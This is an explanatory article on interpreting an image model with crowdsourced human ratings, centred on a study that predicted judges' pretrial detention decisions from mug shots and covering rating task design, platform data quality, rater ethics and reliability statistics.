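# Using crowdsourced human judgements of images to interpret what a machine-learning model has learned

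## The problem and the example used throughout

Machine-learning models can predict from images whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat, how much pain a patient feels in an X-rayed knee, or whether a judge will keep a defendant in jail. Developers can measure how often a model is right without knowing what in the image its predictions depend on. One way to find out is to pay people on online platforms to rate, choose between or describe the same images, and then compare their judgements with what the model computed. Each judgement is called a crowdsourced label, and the person who gives it is called a rater.

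*Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) applies the whole method to decisions by American judges. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a neural network on mug shots (police photographs of arrested people) to predict whom a judge would detain before trial. They then used paid raters to work out which features of the photographs the predictions were based on. They contrast this with a 2021 study that produced predictions without an explanation. In that study, Pierson and colleagues trained a network that predicted patients' pain from knee X-rays better than clinicians could. The X-rays evidently show damage that medicine does not yet recognise, but the study could not identify that damage. Ludwig and Mullainathan wanted an explanation because once a feature has a name, other researchers can look for it in new patients or new courtrooms and test it.

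### Why the parameters are no help

We can interpret a simple statistical model by reading its coefficients. A regression of detention on age and prior convictions, for example, has one coefficient for each of these named quantities. Even this takes some care, because when two predictors rise and fall together, one coefficient can be larger and the other smaller in a new sample while the predictions hardly change.

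An image has no named quantities to attach coefficients to. A black-and-white picture of 512 by 512 pixels is a list of 262,144 numbers, and a colour picture has three times as many. The meaning of each number depends on the numbers around it, so the same dark pixel may belong to an eyebrow in one photograph and to a collar in the next. A convolutional neural network, the usual kind of model for images, processes a picture in layers. Its early layers respond to edges and corners, later ones to combinations of these that resemble an eye or a nose, and still later ones to the arrangement of a face. The model may have tens of millions of parameters, each a weight on a pixel or on some intermediate quantity that nobody has named, so a researcher can't learn anything useful from finding that a certain pixel has a large weight.

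Condensing the pixels into fewer variables first does not help either. One standard method uses "eigenfaces", a small set of template faces that can be added together in different proportions to approximate every face in a collection. Nine eigenfaces capture 62% of the variation in the mug shots, but Ludwig and Mullainathan got little insight from them. Adding faces together pixel by pixel does not produce anything that looks like a face, so the templates do not correspond to features that people would recognise.

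Human judgements provide named quantities that the pixels lack. Suppose raters score every photograph for how trustworthy the face looks. These scores are then a variable, like age or prior convictions, and a researcher can check whether they correlate with the model's output. The raters serve as a measuring instrument, because their scores have a known meaning and the researcher can estimate the error by having several people judge the same picture.

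The raters should be independent of the research team. A researcher who studies a model's outputs may project ideas onto them, as people do with ink blots, and nobody could then separate the method's contribution from the researcher's imagination. The raters should also judge the same images that the model works on. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried a ready-made model of facial impressions, which other researchers had built from millions of labels on synthetic faces, and found that their mug shots did not map onto it in any meaningful way. Even in a careful study, raters cannot name a concept that people do not yet have.

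### Score, unit and similarity space

"What does the model respond to?" can be a question about any of three objects, and each calls for a different kind of judgement.

The prediction score is the single number the model outputs for an image, such as a detention probability of 0.3. Raters can judge the same images on familiar qualities, or they can look at pairs of synthetic images that differ mainly in the features that change the prediction score and try to describe the difference.

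A unit is one neuron, or one direction in the network's internal activity, that a researcher treats as a detector of something. The network in the mug-shot study condenses each photograph into 2,048 internal numbers before making a prediction. To interpret one of these numbers, a researcher can collect the images for which it is highest and ask raters what they have in common.

In a similarity space, all the network's internal numbers for an image together determine its position, so images that the network represents similarly lie close together. The corresponding human evidence is a similarity judgement, in which a rater chooses which images in a small group are most or least alike.

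An explanation of a model's prediction score may not apply to its individual units or to how it arranges images internally. The score can closely track a person's gender even when no single unit does, because the information is spread over many units. Two networks can also give nearly the same scores while arranging the images quite differently. The mug-shot study concerns the prediction score.

### The mug-shot study

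Within 24 to 48 hours of an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The wait is typically two to four months. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) point out in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that, by law, the judge's decision depends on a prediction of how the defendant would behave if released.

The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan downloaded records of 81,166 arrests of 42,353 people in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. The arrests ran from January 2017 to January 2020. The sheriff's office had posted the charges, demographic details and photographs, and state agencies supplied the court decisions and prior convictions. They dropped probation and parole violations, arrests they could not link to a court case, cases closed within three days, and several smaller groups, which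 left 51,751 arrests. In the data behind their main results, judges detained the defendant in 23.3% of cases.

The outcome the model learns to predict is a little cruder than the word "detained" suggests. In the working paper that preceded the article, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2023) counted defendants as released if they left jail within three days of arrest. A defendant who was offered bail but could not raise the money therefore counts as detained. Their reason is that they had observed judges sometimes setting bail out of reach on purpose. But this definition means that visible signs of poverty could help the network predict detention even where no judge reacted to them.

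The photographs show each person from the front, from the shoulders up, against a grey wall. The network received only the pixels. It was a residual network with 50 layers, already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs, so it could already detect edges and corners. Two details matter for interpreting the network. It was trained to predict gender, race and age as well as detention, so it is likely to represent those traits internally. Although the paper refers to "the face", the pictures usually include part of a shirt, and some defendants appear to be wearing jail jumpsuits.

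A second model, built from decision trees, used the written record: current charge, prior record, age and gender. A weighted average of the two models' outputs gave the prediction based on all the available data.

A large network can fit its training cases almost perfectly, including their chance details, so it should be judged only by its accuracy on other cases. The researchers therefore used some of the arrests to train the network and kept others to test it.

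| Part of the data | Arrests | Share detained | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 22,696 | 23.2% | Fitting the models |
| Validation | 9,604 | 23.3% | The main results in the article |
| Hold-out | 19,009 | 21.4% | A check after the journal had accepted the article |

These add up to 51,309. The working paper has 23,138 arrests in the training part, which makes up the missing 442.

The data are split by person, so all of someone's arrests fall on the same side. The raw data contain nearly two arrests per defendant. If a man's first arrest were in the training data and his second in the validation data, the network could predict the second decision by matching his face and repeating the first. Its measured accuracy would then overstate how well it predicts decisions about people it has not seen. A further 2,730 arrests were removed from the hold-out data to prevent such overlaps.

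They left the hold-out data alone because researchers try many models over the years of writing an article, and some will do well on the validation data by luck. The hold-out data combines a random 30% of the people arrested before mid-July 2019 with 4,759 arrests from the six months after, so it tests the model on new people and on a later period. When they finally opened it, a few coefficients shifted, but the main findings were similar.

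### How accurate the model is

Two measures of accuracy recur in this field. AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", describes how well a score puts cases in order. Draw one detained and one released defendant at random; the AUC is the probability that the detained one has the higher score. Guessing achieves 0.5 and a perfect ordering 1. From the photograph alone, the AUC was 0.625, so the network ordered five such pairs in eight correctly. From everything available it was 0.780. (For telling dogs from cats, it can be about 0.99.) Since 0.5 takes no information at all, the authors count upwards from there:

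(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) = 0.125 / 0.280 = 44.6%

R² is the share of the variance in the outcome that a regression accounts for. The outcome here is 1 for a detained defendant and 0 for a released one, and R² is the proportion by which a model reduces the squared errors that come from predicting 23.3% for everyone. It therefore depends on how close the predictions are to the actual outcomes as well as on their order. R² is about 0.03 for the photograph alone and about 0.11 for the photograph and the written record together. The first figure is 27.3% of the second, or nearer 30% with the less rounded value of 0.033 from the paper's regressions.

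The study's main claim is therefore that the face accounts for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in detention. The popular summary in Chicago Booth's *What's the Next Big Question in the Social Sciences?* gives only the upper end of that range, "as much as 45 percent".

That claim covers only the predictable part of the variation in who goes to jail. The face accounts for about 3% of all the variation, and the best model leaves 89% unexplained. "Predictable" also means predictable by the paper's own model, which had no access to the police narrative or to anything said at the hearing. A model with that information would probably predict better, and the face's share of the predictable variation would shrink. The share also doesn't measure what the photograph adds to the written record, because age and gender are in the record as well as visible in the photograph.

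Even a figure of 3% is compatible with large differences between groups. Detention rates are 20.4 percentage points higher in the quarter of defendants with the highest prediction scores than in the quarter with the lowest. (The article's introduction reverses the two quarters.) The gap is 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes, and 10.2 points between men and women.

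That last gap raises the suspicion that the network has only learned to tell men from women. Controlling for gender tests this by checking whether the score is still associated with detention among defendants of the same gender. If the network had learned only gender, its score would predict nothing when men were compared with other men. A regression controls for many variables at once by giving each one the weight that best fits the outcome while the others are held fixed. It can control only for variables that somebody has measured, and it does so imperfectly when the measurement is poor.

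### A model of the judge

The network predicts what judges do, not whether a defendant will commit a crime, and Ludwig and Mullainathan are careful to distinguish their work from phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the head. But judges are supposed to respond to risk, so the network's score might predict their decisions only because the face happens to indicate risk. They test this with a short calculation.

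A one-unit rise in the prediction score goes with a rise of 0.696 in the detention rate, and a one-unit rise in predicted risk of rearrest goes with a rise of 0.610. If judges used the face purely as a sign of rearrest risk, a one-unit rise in the score would have to go with a rise of 0.696 / 0.610 = 1.141 units in risk. Among released defendants, the rise is 0.613, about half of that. Rearrest can't be observed among detained defendants, who may differ from those released. But for the average across all defendants to reach 1.141, the link between score and rearrest would have to be almost five times as strong among the detained as among the released, which the authors consider implausible. They tentatively conclude that the network has picked up errors in judges' decisions.

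The word "tentatively" seems right, because rearrest depends on what police do as well as what defendants do, and the data contain no usable record of who failed to come to court, the other risk that judges are meant to weigh. But interpreting the model doesn't require settling whether judges are right to react as they do, since something in the photographs is correlated with their decisions either way.

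We can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the network has found something new or rediscovered what people already knew. An AUC of 0.625 could come from a network that only reconstructs gender, age and skin tone from the pixels. It could also come partly from jumpsuits, or from a facial feature that psychologists and defence lawyers have not identified.

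## Collecting labels from online workers

To collect crowdsourced labels, a researcher posts a task on an online marketplace, sets a price and waits for registered workers to take it up. Ludwig and Mullainathan used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the first such marketplace that researchers adopted widely, and Prolific, which caters to academic studies. A few hundred workers can label tens of thousands of photographs this way. The form of the question determines much of what their answers can measure and what can go wrong.

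### Task formats

In a rating task, the rater sees one image and scores it for a named quality, such as trustworthiness on a scale of 1 to 9. The average over several raters measures how strongly the image gives that impression. Rating requires relatively few judgements, because the number grows only in proportion to the number of images. But people use scales differently: one rater's 4 may mean the same as another's 6, and cautious raters stay near the middle. When raters score the same face on several qualities at once, a good overall impression tends to raise all the scores, which psychologists call a halo effect.

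A choice between two images removes the differences in how people use a scale, since the rater only decides which face looks more trustworthy. It can also pick up differences too small to change a rating by a whole point. The researcher can match the two images on gender or age, so that raters can't rely on those. A choice gives an order and no amount, however. To obtain a score for each image, researchers can fit a model in which every image i has a strength s(i), and

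P(i chosen over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(i) − s(j)))

Two equally strong images each win half the time, and an image one unit stronger than its opponent wins 73% of the time. Estimating the strengths takes many comparisons. The 9,604 validation photographs in the mug-shot study form about 46 million pairs, of which raters can see only a tiny sample. Some raters also favour one side of the screen, so the researcher should randomise which image appears on the left.

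In the odd-one-out format, the rater sees three images, A, B and C, and picks the one that fits least well with the others. Picking C means that A and B are the most alike. The researcher doesn't have to name any quality, so the format suits similarity judgements, which aim to learn what people themselves attend to. It is expensive because 100 images form 161,700 different triples. The answers also depend on which images appear together. For example, two men may look alike when the third image shows a woman, but different when it shows a man the same age as one of them.

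A yes-or-no check tests a description that someone has already proposed. If a researcher suspects that a unit detects collared shirts, raters can look at images that activate it strongly and images that don't, and say whether each one shows a collared shirt. The task is quick and cheap, but many people tend to answer "yes" when a description is only roughly right. They would also answer "yes" to "a person" for every mug shot, which wouldn't show what activates the unit. Including images that don't activate the unit guards against this, as does including decoy descriptions that the researcher knows to be wrong.

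Only free descriptions let raters name something the researcher had not thought of, but they take longer to write and somebody has to sort them. Ludwig and Mullainathan had three research assistants sort the comments into categories the assistants devised themselves, and counted a comment under a category when at least two assistants agreed. Opposites formed a single feature, so "short hair" and "long hair" went together, while curly and straight hair formed another. A comment such as "ears" received a tag but was too vague to measure. Free descriptions also favour whatever is easy to put into words, so raters may respond to the proportions of a face but write about the beard.

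In the last format, raters forecast the outcome, get feedback and are paid for accuracy. Raters on Prolific looked at 50 pairs of mug shots, matched on gender, race and five-year age band, and picked the person they thought the judge had detained. They learned the answer after each pick. They earned $3.00 for taking part and 5 cents for every correct pick. These guesses can draw on knowledge that raters could not put into words.

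The bonus is a weaker incentive than it looks, because a rater who guesses at random earns $4.25 on average and a perfect one earns $5.50, a difference of two and a half cents per percentage point of accuracy. Feedback also changes what the task measures. Ludwig and Mullainathan discarded each rater's first 10 answers as practice, and the remaining 40 reflect both what the rater believed beforehand and what they learned during the task. That suits their purpose, because it gives people every chance to do as well as the network, but it would be a poor way to find out what people believed before they started. Matching photographs into pairs also meant that about 21% of the validation photographs received no guess, because they had no suitable partner.

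### The mug-shot protocol

The county's records contain a defendant's age and race but not the impression the defendant's face makes. Ludwig and Mullainathan collected these impressions through a series of paid tasks.

| Task | Raters | Pay | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying test | 600 on Mechanical Turk | 8¢ per image | 25 images each |
| Main ratings | 343 who qualified | 8¢ per image | 32,881 images |
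| Further ratings, including new features | the same 343 | 5¢ per image | the same images |
| Quality check | 40 of the qualified | 5¢ per image | 100 images, 10 labels each |
| Stereotypically Black appearance | 35 of the qualified | 5¢ per image | the same images |
| Perceived mental illness, social status and baby-facedness | 42 of the qualified | about 5¢ per image | 9,604 images, at least 3 labels each |
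| Forecasts of detention | 595 on Prolific | $3.00 plus 5¢ per correct pick | 29,750 pairs shown |

In the main task, each worker labeled 25 photographs. For each one, the worker typed an estimate of the person's age, selected a race, chose the closest skin tone from an 18-point scale of swatches, and rated several impressions with sliders.

Age, race and skin tone are easy to see, so the researchers collected one label per image for each of them. To test whether one was enough, they had workers label each of 100 photographs ten times and found that the extra labels added little. They could also check the age labels against the true ages in the records, and the correlation between the two was 0.79.

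When a photograph has only one label, that label depends on one person's habits. For the validation images, 77 raters supplied 10,555 skin-tone labels, or about 137 each. If one rater tended to pick darker swatches, nothing would correct for this in most of the photographs they labelled.

The sliders covered trustworthiness, dominance, attractiveness and competence, each from 1 to 9. The choice draws on a 2008 study by the psychologists Oosterhof and Todorov, who found that trustworthiness and dominance together account for about 80% of the variation in how people describe faces. Other research had linked attractiveness and competence to decisions about whom to hire or vote for. Because these qualities are less obvious than age, the researchers collected at least three labels per training image and five per validation image. That makes about 122,000 rated photographs, which at 8 cents each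 would cost a little under $10,000 before platform fees.

The mug shots' average ratings were all below the scale's midpoint of 5: 3.2 for trustworthiness, 3.8 for both attractiveness and competence, and 4.3 for dominance. Raters may judge people more harshly in mug shots, or people may look worse than usual after an arrest. A uniform shift across photographs does no harm in a regression, which uses only the differences between them. But if many raters mostly use the bottom third of the scale, they have less room to express those differences.

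The main rating task also had a slider for how well groomed the person looked, a feature that other raters had proposed at a later stage of the study. The workers who rated grooming were therefore independent of those who had proposed it, but the same 343 workers also rated trustworthiness and attractiveness in the same task. Any halo effect would make grooming overlap more with these familiar impressions, which would make it harder to show that grooming was something new.

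### Screening, pay and wording

Some workers click through a task without looking. Researchers usually guard against this with attention checks, questions that anyone who reads them should answer in a predictable way. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, review the evidence on how well these checks work. In one personality survey, 15% of respondents gave incoherent answers, and about 2% of all respondents did so but still passed the checks. Checks can also wrongly flag careful people. When one survey asked for a response to "All my friends are aliens", a participant replied that everyone is an alien if there is other life out there. Researchers have also found that including checks changes how participants experience a survey.

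A researcher can build checks into an image task by including photographs of people whose age is on record or by showing the same photograph twice. The researcher can also check response times. Douglas and colleagues cite research in which quality dropped when people spent less than one second on an item.

A qualifying test like the one in the mug-shot study works on the same principle, since it tests workers on the kind of photograph they will later rate. But a researcher who keeps only the raters who agree with the majority will also exclude people who see faces differently, and the high agreement in the final data will partly be a result of that selection.

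Pay affects how carefully workers answer because it determines how fast they must work to earn a reasonable wage. At $7.50 an hour, the rate in Douglas and colleagues' study, 8 cents pays for 38 seconds of work. The main mug-shot task required eight answers per photograph, which leaves under five seconds for each. That is long enough for the first impressions these scales are supposed to record, but it would be too short for a careful comparison of two similar faces.

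The order of images matters because people judge each face against those they have just seen. After ten dishevelled defendants, an ordinary one looks tidy. Shuffling the images separately for each rater stops this effect from favouring any particular photograph. Individual ratings are still affected, but averaging over raters reduces the effect.

The wording of a task can suggest an answer to raters. Raters asked to score grooming will look at hair and collars, even if they would not otherwise have noticed them. In the forecast task, raters knew the question was about jail, so they could answer from their idea of what a criminal looks like without finding anything in the pictures. When Ludwig and Mullainathan tested their method on synthetic faces that differed in apparent age, they avoided this by telling raters only that the two faces differed in some hidden characteristic. Raters had to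 work out what it was from the feedback.

The people who sort free descriptions can also be influenced by what they read beforehand. The instructions for the research assistants gave "trustworthy, dangerous looking, competent" as examples of abstract features, and used long and short hair to explain how to treat opposites. The assistants did not know the study's findings, but reading those examples makes it easier to see trustworthiness or hair length in an ambiguous comment. Examples from an unrelated subject, such as houses or dogs, would have explained the rules equally well.

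### How the platforms compare

Mechanical Turk lets researchers filter workers by approval rating, the share of a worker's past tasks that the people who posted them accepted. According to *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, a study of six recruitment platforms, this filter is weak because academic researchers are usually expected to pay everyone who finishes, whatever the quality of the answers. A careless worker or an automated account can therefore keep a nearly perfect rating.

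In *Data Quality of Platforms and Panels for Online Behavioral Research*, Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2021) compared data quality across online platforms and survey panels. They first asked behavioural researchers which aspects of quality mattered most, and arrived at attention, comprehension, honesty and reliability. They then ran two studies with about 4,000 participants in all, drawn from Mechanical Turk, Prolific, CloudResearch (a company that recruits and screens participants) and the survey panels Qualtrics and Dynata. In the study that used quality filters, they found high quality on CloudResearch and Prolific and very low quality on Mechanical Turk. Approval ratings did not predict quality. The worst data came from Mechanical Turk workers who called the site their main source of income but spent only a few hours a week on it.

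Three of the five researchers worked for Prolific. Their first version suggested that using other platforms might be a misuse of research budgets, and *Reply to MTurk, Prolific or panels?* (2021) challenged this claim. According to Douglas and colleagues, the CloudResearch team found that many of their company's quality filters had been switched off. Peer's team then added the study with filters, in which CloudResearch did well. *Erratum to Peer et al. (2021) Data quality of platforms and panels* (2022) later corrected an error that affected female participants in the honesty results. After the reanalysis, participants from Mechanical Turk were still the more likely to behave dishonestly.

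Douglas and colleagues, who had no ties to any of the platforms, recruited 2,729 American adults from four commercial sources and a pool of psychology students, who took part for course credit. On Mechanical Turk, CloudResearch and Prolific, they accepted only people with at least 100 completed surveys and an approval rating of at least 95%, and paid each $0.96. They combined several signs of quality, including attention checks, memory for earlier material, speed and duplicate internet addresses. They then calculated the cost per respondent who gave meaningful answers.

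| Source | Cost per high-quality respondent | Mean age | Women | Black | Four-year degree or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | $1.90 | 37 | 68% | 10% | 51% |
| CloudResearch | $2.00 | 42 | 51% | 8% | 65% |
| Mechanical Turk | $4.36 | 39 | 36% | 15% | 82% |
| Qualtrics | $8.17 | 64 | 67% | 2% | 42% |
| Students | $0.00 | 19 | 62% | 4% | 3% |

Including platform fees, a participant cost about $1.15 on Mechanical Turk (20% fee) and $1.25 on Prolific (30% fee). The costs in the table therefore imply that roughly a quarter of the Mechanical Turk respondents gave usable data, compared with about two-thirds on Prolific. The Mechanical Turk respondents had all passed the approval filter, so their low rate of usable data agrees with Peer and colleagues' finding that the filter does little to improve data quality.

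The mug-shot ratings may be less reliable because they came from Mechanical Turk, though the researchers screened workers with their own qualifying test, which 257 of the 600 failed. CloudResearch also sells a tool that recruits through Mechanical Turk, so good screening can evidently find reliable people there. Both platform comparisons used questionnaires rather than photographs, and both predate the widespread use of chatbots, which now let workers produce a plausible free-text description without looking at the image.

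### Whom the raters can stand for

People who pass every quality check may still be the wrong people to ask. In Douglas and colleagues' samples, between 68% and 95% of participants were white, while 69% of the defendants in the mug-shot data were Black. If the raters in the mug-shot study were similar, white workers made most of the judgements about how trustworthy or dominant Black defendants looked. Raters' politics may also affect their judgements about crime, and in Douglas and colleagues' Mechanical Turk sample, 46% were strong Democrats and 22% were strong Republicans.

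How much it matters that online workers differ from judges depends on what the label is for. Skin tone and grooming are visible in the photograph, so a rater doesn't need to resemble a judge to report them. Trustworthiness is an impression that exists only in an observer. If the researcher wants to know what impression the judge formed, online workers may be poor stand-ins, because a judge sees the defendant in court, knows the charge, and has seen thousands of defendants before.

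Ludwig and Mullainathan also compared the crowd with fifteen staff members of a public defender's office and a legal aid society, who made 360 forecasts from mug shots. After controlling for known determinants, the defendants they picked were 29 percentage points more likely to have been detained, nearly four times the figure for the Prolific workers. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 16 points, and defence staff aren't judges. Still, it suggests that experience in the courts lets people recognise things in a face that the general public can't.

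The gap would be wider for medical images. An online worker can say whether one X-ray looks darker than another but cannot name most of what a radiologist sees, so describing what a medical model responds to requires at least some expert raters.

Impressions of faces may not carry over from one country to another. For one of their experiments, Ludwig and Mullainathan accepted only workers based in the United States and released the task during American business hours. This restriction makes sense because the court decisions they studied came from North Carolina. A study of courts in India or Brazil would need local raters, who may associate different features with trustworthiness or may not see it as one of the main ways faces differ.

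### The people in the photographs

The workers saw a consent screen before they began, but the people in the mug shots were given no such choice. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that the university's ethics board exempted the project from full review because it relied on secondary analysis of public data. That description fits the arrest records well, but the study also paid about 1,200 workers to look at real photographs of identifiable people who had been arrested but not, at that point, convicted.

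The researchers printed only synthetic faces, to spare the people who had been arrested, and only those of non-Hispanic white men, to avoid adding to the stereotype that links Black people with crime. The raters, however, saw real photographs, in roughly the racial mix of the jail. Those in the forecast task also learned from the feedback which of two real people the judge had detained. The two people in each pair were of the same race, so at least raters could not learn from the feedback that Black defendants are detained more often than white ones.

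The tasks may also affect the workers. The researchers gave a sensitive-content warning to workers who rated how stereotypically Black a face looked. Hundreds of others rated faces, most of them Black, for dominance and trustworthiness, spending a few seconds on each.

Public availability is also a weaker justification than it seems, because it can be temporary. The sheriff's website covers only the past three years of arrests, so a photograph can stay in a research file long after it has left the site. Synthetic faces would avoid most of these problems, and they work well for studying what changes a prediction score. But they can't replace real photographs when the aim is to find out how a known determinant relates to a judge's actual decisions, because judges have made no decisions about synthetic defendants. Researchers can show each real face to only as many raters as the measurement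 needs, keep names and charges off the screen, and delete the images when the analysis is complete.

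## How much a label measures

Suppose five workers rate the trustworthiness of a mug shot as 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6 on the 1 to 9 scale. The average is 3.6, but five other workers would probably have given a different average. Before comparing such averages with a model's prediction scores, a researcher needs to know how much they depend on the photograph and how much on which workers rated it.

Agreement is how closely different raters' labels for the same images match, usually expressed as the correlation between two raters' labels. Reliability is the share of the variance in a label, or in an average of labels, that would recur with a new set of raters. Validity is whether the label measures what the researcher meant it to.

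Raters can agree with one another and still be wrong. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) note in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* that people tend to agree about which faces look trustworthy, but that there is limited evidence these impressions are accurate. Trustworthiness ratings can therefore be a good measure of the impression a face makes, which is all the mug-shot study requires, even if they are a poor measure of the person's honesty.

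### What averaging does

We can treat each label as the sum of two parts. One is the impression the image makes on raters in general, which varies across images with variance S. The other differs from rater to rater and has variance E. Two raters share only the first part, so the correlation between them is r = S / (S + E). Averaging k labels leaves S unchanged and reduces E to E/k, because independent errors partly cancel. Rewriting S / (S + E/k) in terms of r gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

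reliability of an average of k labels = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the mug-shot study, two raters' labels had a correlation of 0.765 for skin tone and 0.741 for age. With one label per image, these are also the reliabilities. For how well groomed a defendant looked, the correlation was only 0.14. Ludwig and Mullainathan collected an average of 3.2 grooming labels per training image and 10.8 per validation image, so the reliabilities are:

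(3.2 × 0.14) / (1 + 2.2 × 0.14) = 0.34

(10.8 × 0.14) / (1 + 9.8 × 0.14) = 0.64

Noise therefore makes up about two-thirds of the variance in the training averages and about a third in the validation averages. The validation labels are good enough to detect a relationship across thousands of photographs, but they are a weak basis for saying that one defendant looks tidier than another.

The test that led the researchers to settle for one label for age and skin tone understates the benefit of collecting more. They checked how well the average of the first few labels predicted the next one, and the correlation rose only from 0.733 with one label to 0.837 with nine. But the next label is a single noisy judgement, so even a perfect average could not correlate with it above √0.733, or 0.86. By the Spearman–Brown formula, nine labels raise the reliability of the average from 0.73 to 0.96. Using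 one label may still have been a sensible way to save resources.

### What Cronbach's alpha describes

For trustworthiness and the other three psychological traits, Ludwig and Mullainathan report Cronbach's alpha, which ranges from 0.87 to 0.98. When k raters judge the same images, it is

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the raters' variances / variance of their total)

If the raters' judgements were unrelated, the variance of their total would equal the sum of their separate variances, and alpha would be 0. The more they agree, the more the total varies from image to image, and the closer alpha comes to 1. If every rater's scores have the same variance, alpha equals the result of the Spearman–Brown formula with the average correlation between raters as r.

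Alpha therefore describes the average of k labels, and it rises with k even if the raters agree no better. Kramer and colleagues showed this by asking students how much strangers in photographs resembled the students' own parents. The students had different parents, so they had no reason to agree, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.08. Alpha was still 0.48 with ten raters. With an average correlation of 0.10, 80 raters would give an alpha of 0.90, which many readers would take as strong agreement.

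The mug-shot alphas come from a quality check that collected ten labels per photograph. If the calculation used all ten, the published alphas overstate the reliability of the main data, which has three labels per photograph for training and five for validation. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an alpha of 0.87 with ten labels implies a correlation of 0.40 between two raters, which gives a reliability of about 0.67 in the training data and 0.77 in the validation data. For the trait with an alpha of 0.98, the reliabilities are 0.94 and 0.96. These are respectable figures, but the weakest trait is measured noticeably less well than the published range suggests.

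Alpha also ignores differences in how high or low raters score overall. These differences do not matter when everyone rates every image, because a generous rater raises all the averages equally. In the main mug-shot data, however, each of the 343 workers saw only some of the photographs, so a generous worker raised the averages of only those photographs. This may partly explain why ten grooming labels would have a reliability of only 0.62, much lower than the traits, although tidiness seems no harder to see than trustworthiness. The grooming correlation compares labels from different workers in the main data, so it would include differences in generosity. If these differences are the cause, they also affect the trait ratings in the main data, and the reliability of those ratings is lower than the figures above. Subtracting each worker's average before combining the labels would remove most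 of the effect, provided that the photographs were assigned at random.

### Error and taste

Raters disagree partly because they are inconsistent and partly because they see images differently, but the Spearman–Brown formula treats all disagreement as error. A rater who gives a face 4 in one session and 6 in the next is inconsistent, while one who gives it 6 both times, when everyone else gives it 4, sees the face differently. Psychologists call this stable personal component of ratings "private taste" and the component that raters have in common "shared taste".

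Researchers can separate private taste from inconsistency only if the same people rate the same images twice. In *Once More*, Hönekopp (2006) argued that experts on attractiveness had misread high alphas as proof that people's standards are largely shared. In the first of his three experiments, private taste accounted for 49% of the variance that was stable over time. He also showed that alpha can reach 0.95 even when private and shared taste contribute equally, because averaging over many raters removes the private part.

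Kramer and colleagues extended this work to other traits. Ten students per trait rated 200 photographs of celebrities, half of whom were chosen to be unfamiliar, and then had to rate them all again without warning. The table gives the results for the unfamiliar faces. The reliabilities in the third column come from the Spearman–Brown formula.

| Judgement | Correlation between two raters | Reliability of five labels | Private share of stable variance |
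|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (feminine to masculine) | 0.79 | 0.95 | 21% |
| Age | 0.76 | 0.94 | 18% |
| Attractiveness | 0.61 | 0.89 | 31% |
| Trustworthiness | 0.46 | 0.81 | 41% |
| Dominance | 0.37 | 0.75 | 55% |
| Resemblance to own parent | 0.08 | 0.30 | 82% |

For dominance, a rater's first and second scores had a correlation of 0.62, well above the 0.37 between different raters, so much of the disagreement between raters was stable. But the samples were small and were mostly young white women. The second round also followed soon after the first, so a mood that lasted an hour would be counted as part of a rater's taste.

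The balance between private and shared taste depends on the faces and the raters as well as on the question. Kramer and colleagues suggest that they found less private taste for attractiveness than Hönekopp because their faces covered a wider range of ages, and students tend to agree that older faces are less attractive. *Facial attractiveness*, a review of this research, reports that private taste matters more when the raters are a mixed group or the faces are similar. A correlation measured on varied mug shots would therefore probably be too high for a study of men of the same age. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) found that private taste was particularly strong for abstract artworks.

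Private taste is also related to social ties. Mind Hacks' *Social influences on the beautiful face* (2008) describes a study by Bronstad and Russell in which family members and friends were more likely than others to agree on whether a face was attractive. A twin study covered in Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder* found that even identical twins disagreed, and that differences in preference came mostly from experiences unique to each person.

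Averaging raters' judgements discards individual taste, which suits the mug-shot study reasonably well. The network learned from many judges' decisions without being told which judge had made them, so it could mainly learn what those decisions had in common. Averaging would be wrong for a model of one judge or one radiologist, because the model also learns that person's habits. It can also hide a disagreement between groups. If half the raters think a beard makes a man look mature and the other half think it makes him look neglected, beards will appear not to matter in the average. A researcher who suspects this should have some raters repeat the task and compare the averages of different groups before pooling them.

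### The noise ceiling

Even a model that reproduced exactly the impression each image makes on raters in general would not have a correlation of 1 with noisy labels. Its correlation with an average of k labels would be the square root of that average's reliability, a limit called the noise ceiling. For grooming, the ceiling is √0.34 = 0.59 in the training data and √0.64 = 0.80 in the validation data, so a correlation of 0.55 would be close to perfect in the training data but mediocre in the validation data.

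A model's correlation with a worker's labels can be higher than the correlation between two workers' labels. For grooming, two workers' labels have a correlation of 0.14, but a perfect model's correlation with a single worker's label would be √0.14, or about 0.37, because only the worker's label contains noise. A model that agrees with people better than they agree with each other may therefore still be far from perfect.

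To estimate the correlation with noise-free labels, divide the observed one by the ceiling:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability

If both quantities are noisy, as when two sets of ratings are compared, dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities corrects for the noise. For R², which is a squared correlation when there is one predictor, the divisor is the reliability itself.

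The single age labels had a correlation of 0.789 with the defendants' recorded ages. Their ceiling is √0.741 = 0.861, so the corrected correlation is 0.789 / 0.861 = 0.92. This is roughly how well the average guess of a very large crowd would match the records. Hiring more raters would not close the remaining gap, which is a matter of validity, because some people look older or younger than they are.

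Noise also sets a minimum for prediction errors. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a model to predict grooming ratings from photographs, and its predictions for new images were off by an average of 0.63 points. They attribute part of this error to noise in the labels. We can estimate how much if we assume that they compared the predictions with the validation averages and that the ratings and errors follow a bell curve. The averages have a standard deviation of 1.01, so always guessing the mean would be off by about 0.81 points on average. A perfect model would still be off by about 0.49 because of the noise. The actual model achieved a little over half of the possible improvement over guessing the mean.

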